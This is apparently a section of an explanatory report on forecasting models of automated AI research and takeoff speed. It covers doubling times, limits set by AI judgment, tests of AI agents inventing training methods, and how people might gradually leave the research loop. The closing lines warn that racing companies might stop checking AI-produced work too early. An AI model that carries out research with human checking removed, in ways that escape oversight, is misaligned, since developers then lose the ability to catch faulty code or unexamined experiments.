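In the AI Futures Model, each doubling of AI's effect on research can take more or less time than the last. In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs and only AI's judgment about what to research improving, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, but less time in 38% of simulations. The August version made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding a delay that the earlier version had left out. A better algorithm doesn't help until the company has trained a new model with it, which takes time and chips.

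### Limits from judgment

Taking people out of the loop speeds up research only if the AI makes good enough decisions without them. In the example with experiments, an AI working alone finishes 1.45 times as many projects as it would with people involved. If its projects are on average less than 69% as valuable as the ones people would have chosen and corrected, research slows down. Bad decisions do more harm when chips are scarce, because every badly chosen experiment takes the place of a good one.

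*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The test covered only one method, and matching a published success is harder than doing useful everyday research. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, cites preliminary results that point the other way. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, on tasks with verifiable answers.

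AI may improve more slowly at judgment that nobody can easily verify. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two kinds of judgment. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which a company can test. The other is knowing whether a good score reflects anything of real value. He assumes that AI improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast as at the first, and he includes the time researchers spend overseeing agents. In this variant, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds of judgment improve equally fast. The 20-month difference shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed slower rate, but it isn't evidence that the rate is correct.

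The same problem arises between AI research and other work. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or business to surpass experts in those fields, and it may be able to collect that data only as fast as real-world events allow.

### How people might leave the loop

The last step brings a sudden jump only if people leave all at once. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) describes a first milestone at which AI could make some progress without people, however slowly. Cotra calls AI research fully automated when a leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. Even then, the company would have a reason to keep them. Before that, the company can stop checking some kinds of work while still checking others, as screening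 programmes can drop a second reader for low-risk scans. The hours spent on handoffs and verification would then shrink over months or years, and the speedup would grow gradually.

The two models also differ on the last stage of automating coding, and neither has data on that stage. In the AI Futures Model, the automated share of coding follows a curve that would level off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of ability. Kwa's curve approaches 100% without reaching it. If the AI Futures Model's curve leveled off at 100% instead, people would still do about 5% of the work at the point where the model now has all coding automated, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 21. Kwa considers the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

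Companies racing each other might also stop checking too early. The harm would appear only later, in models trained with faulty code or on the basis of experiments nobody examined.
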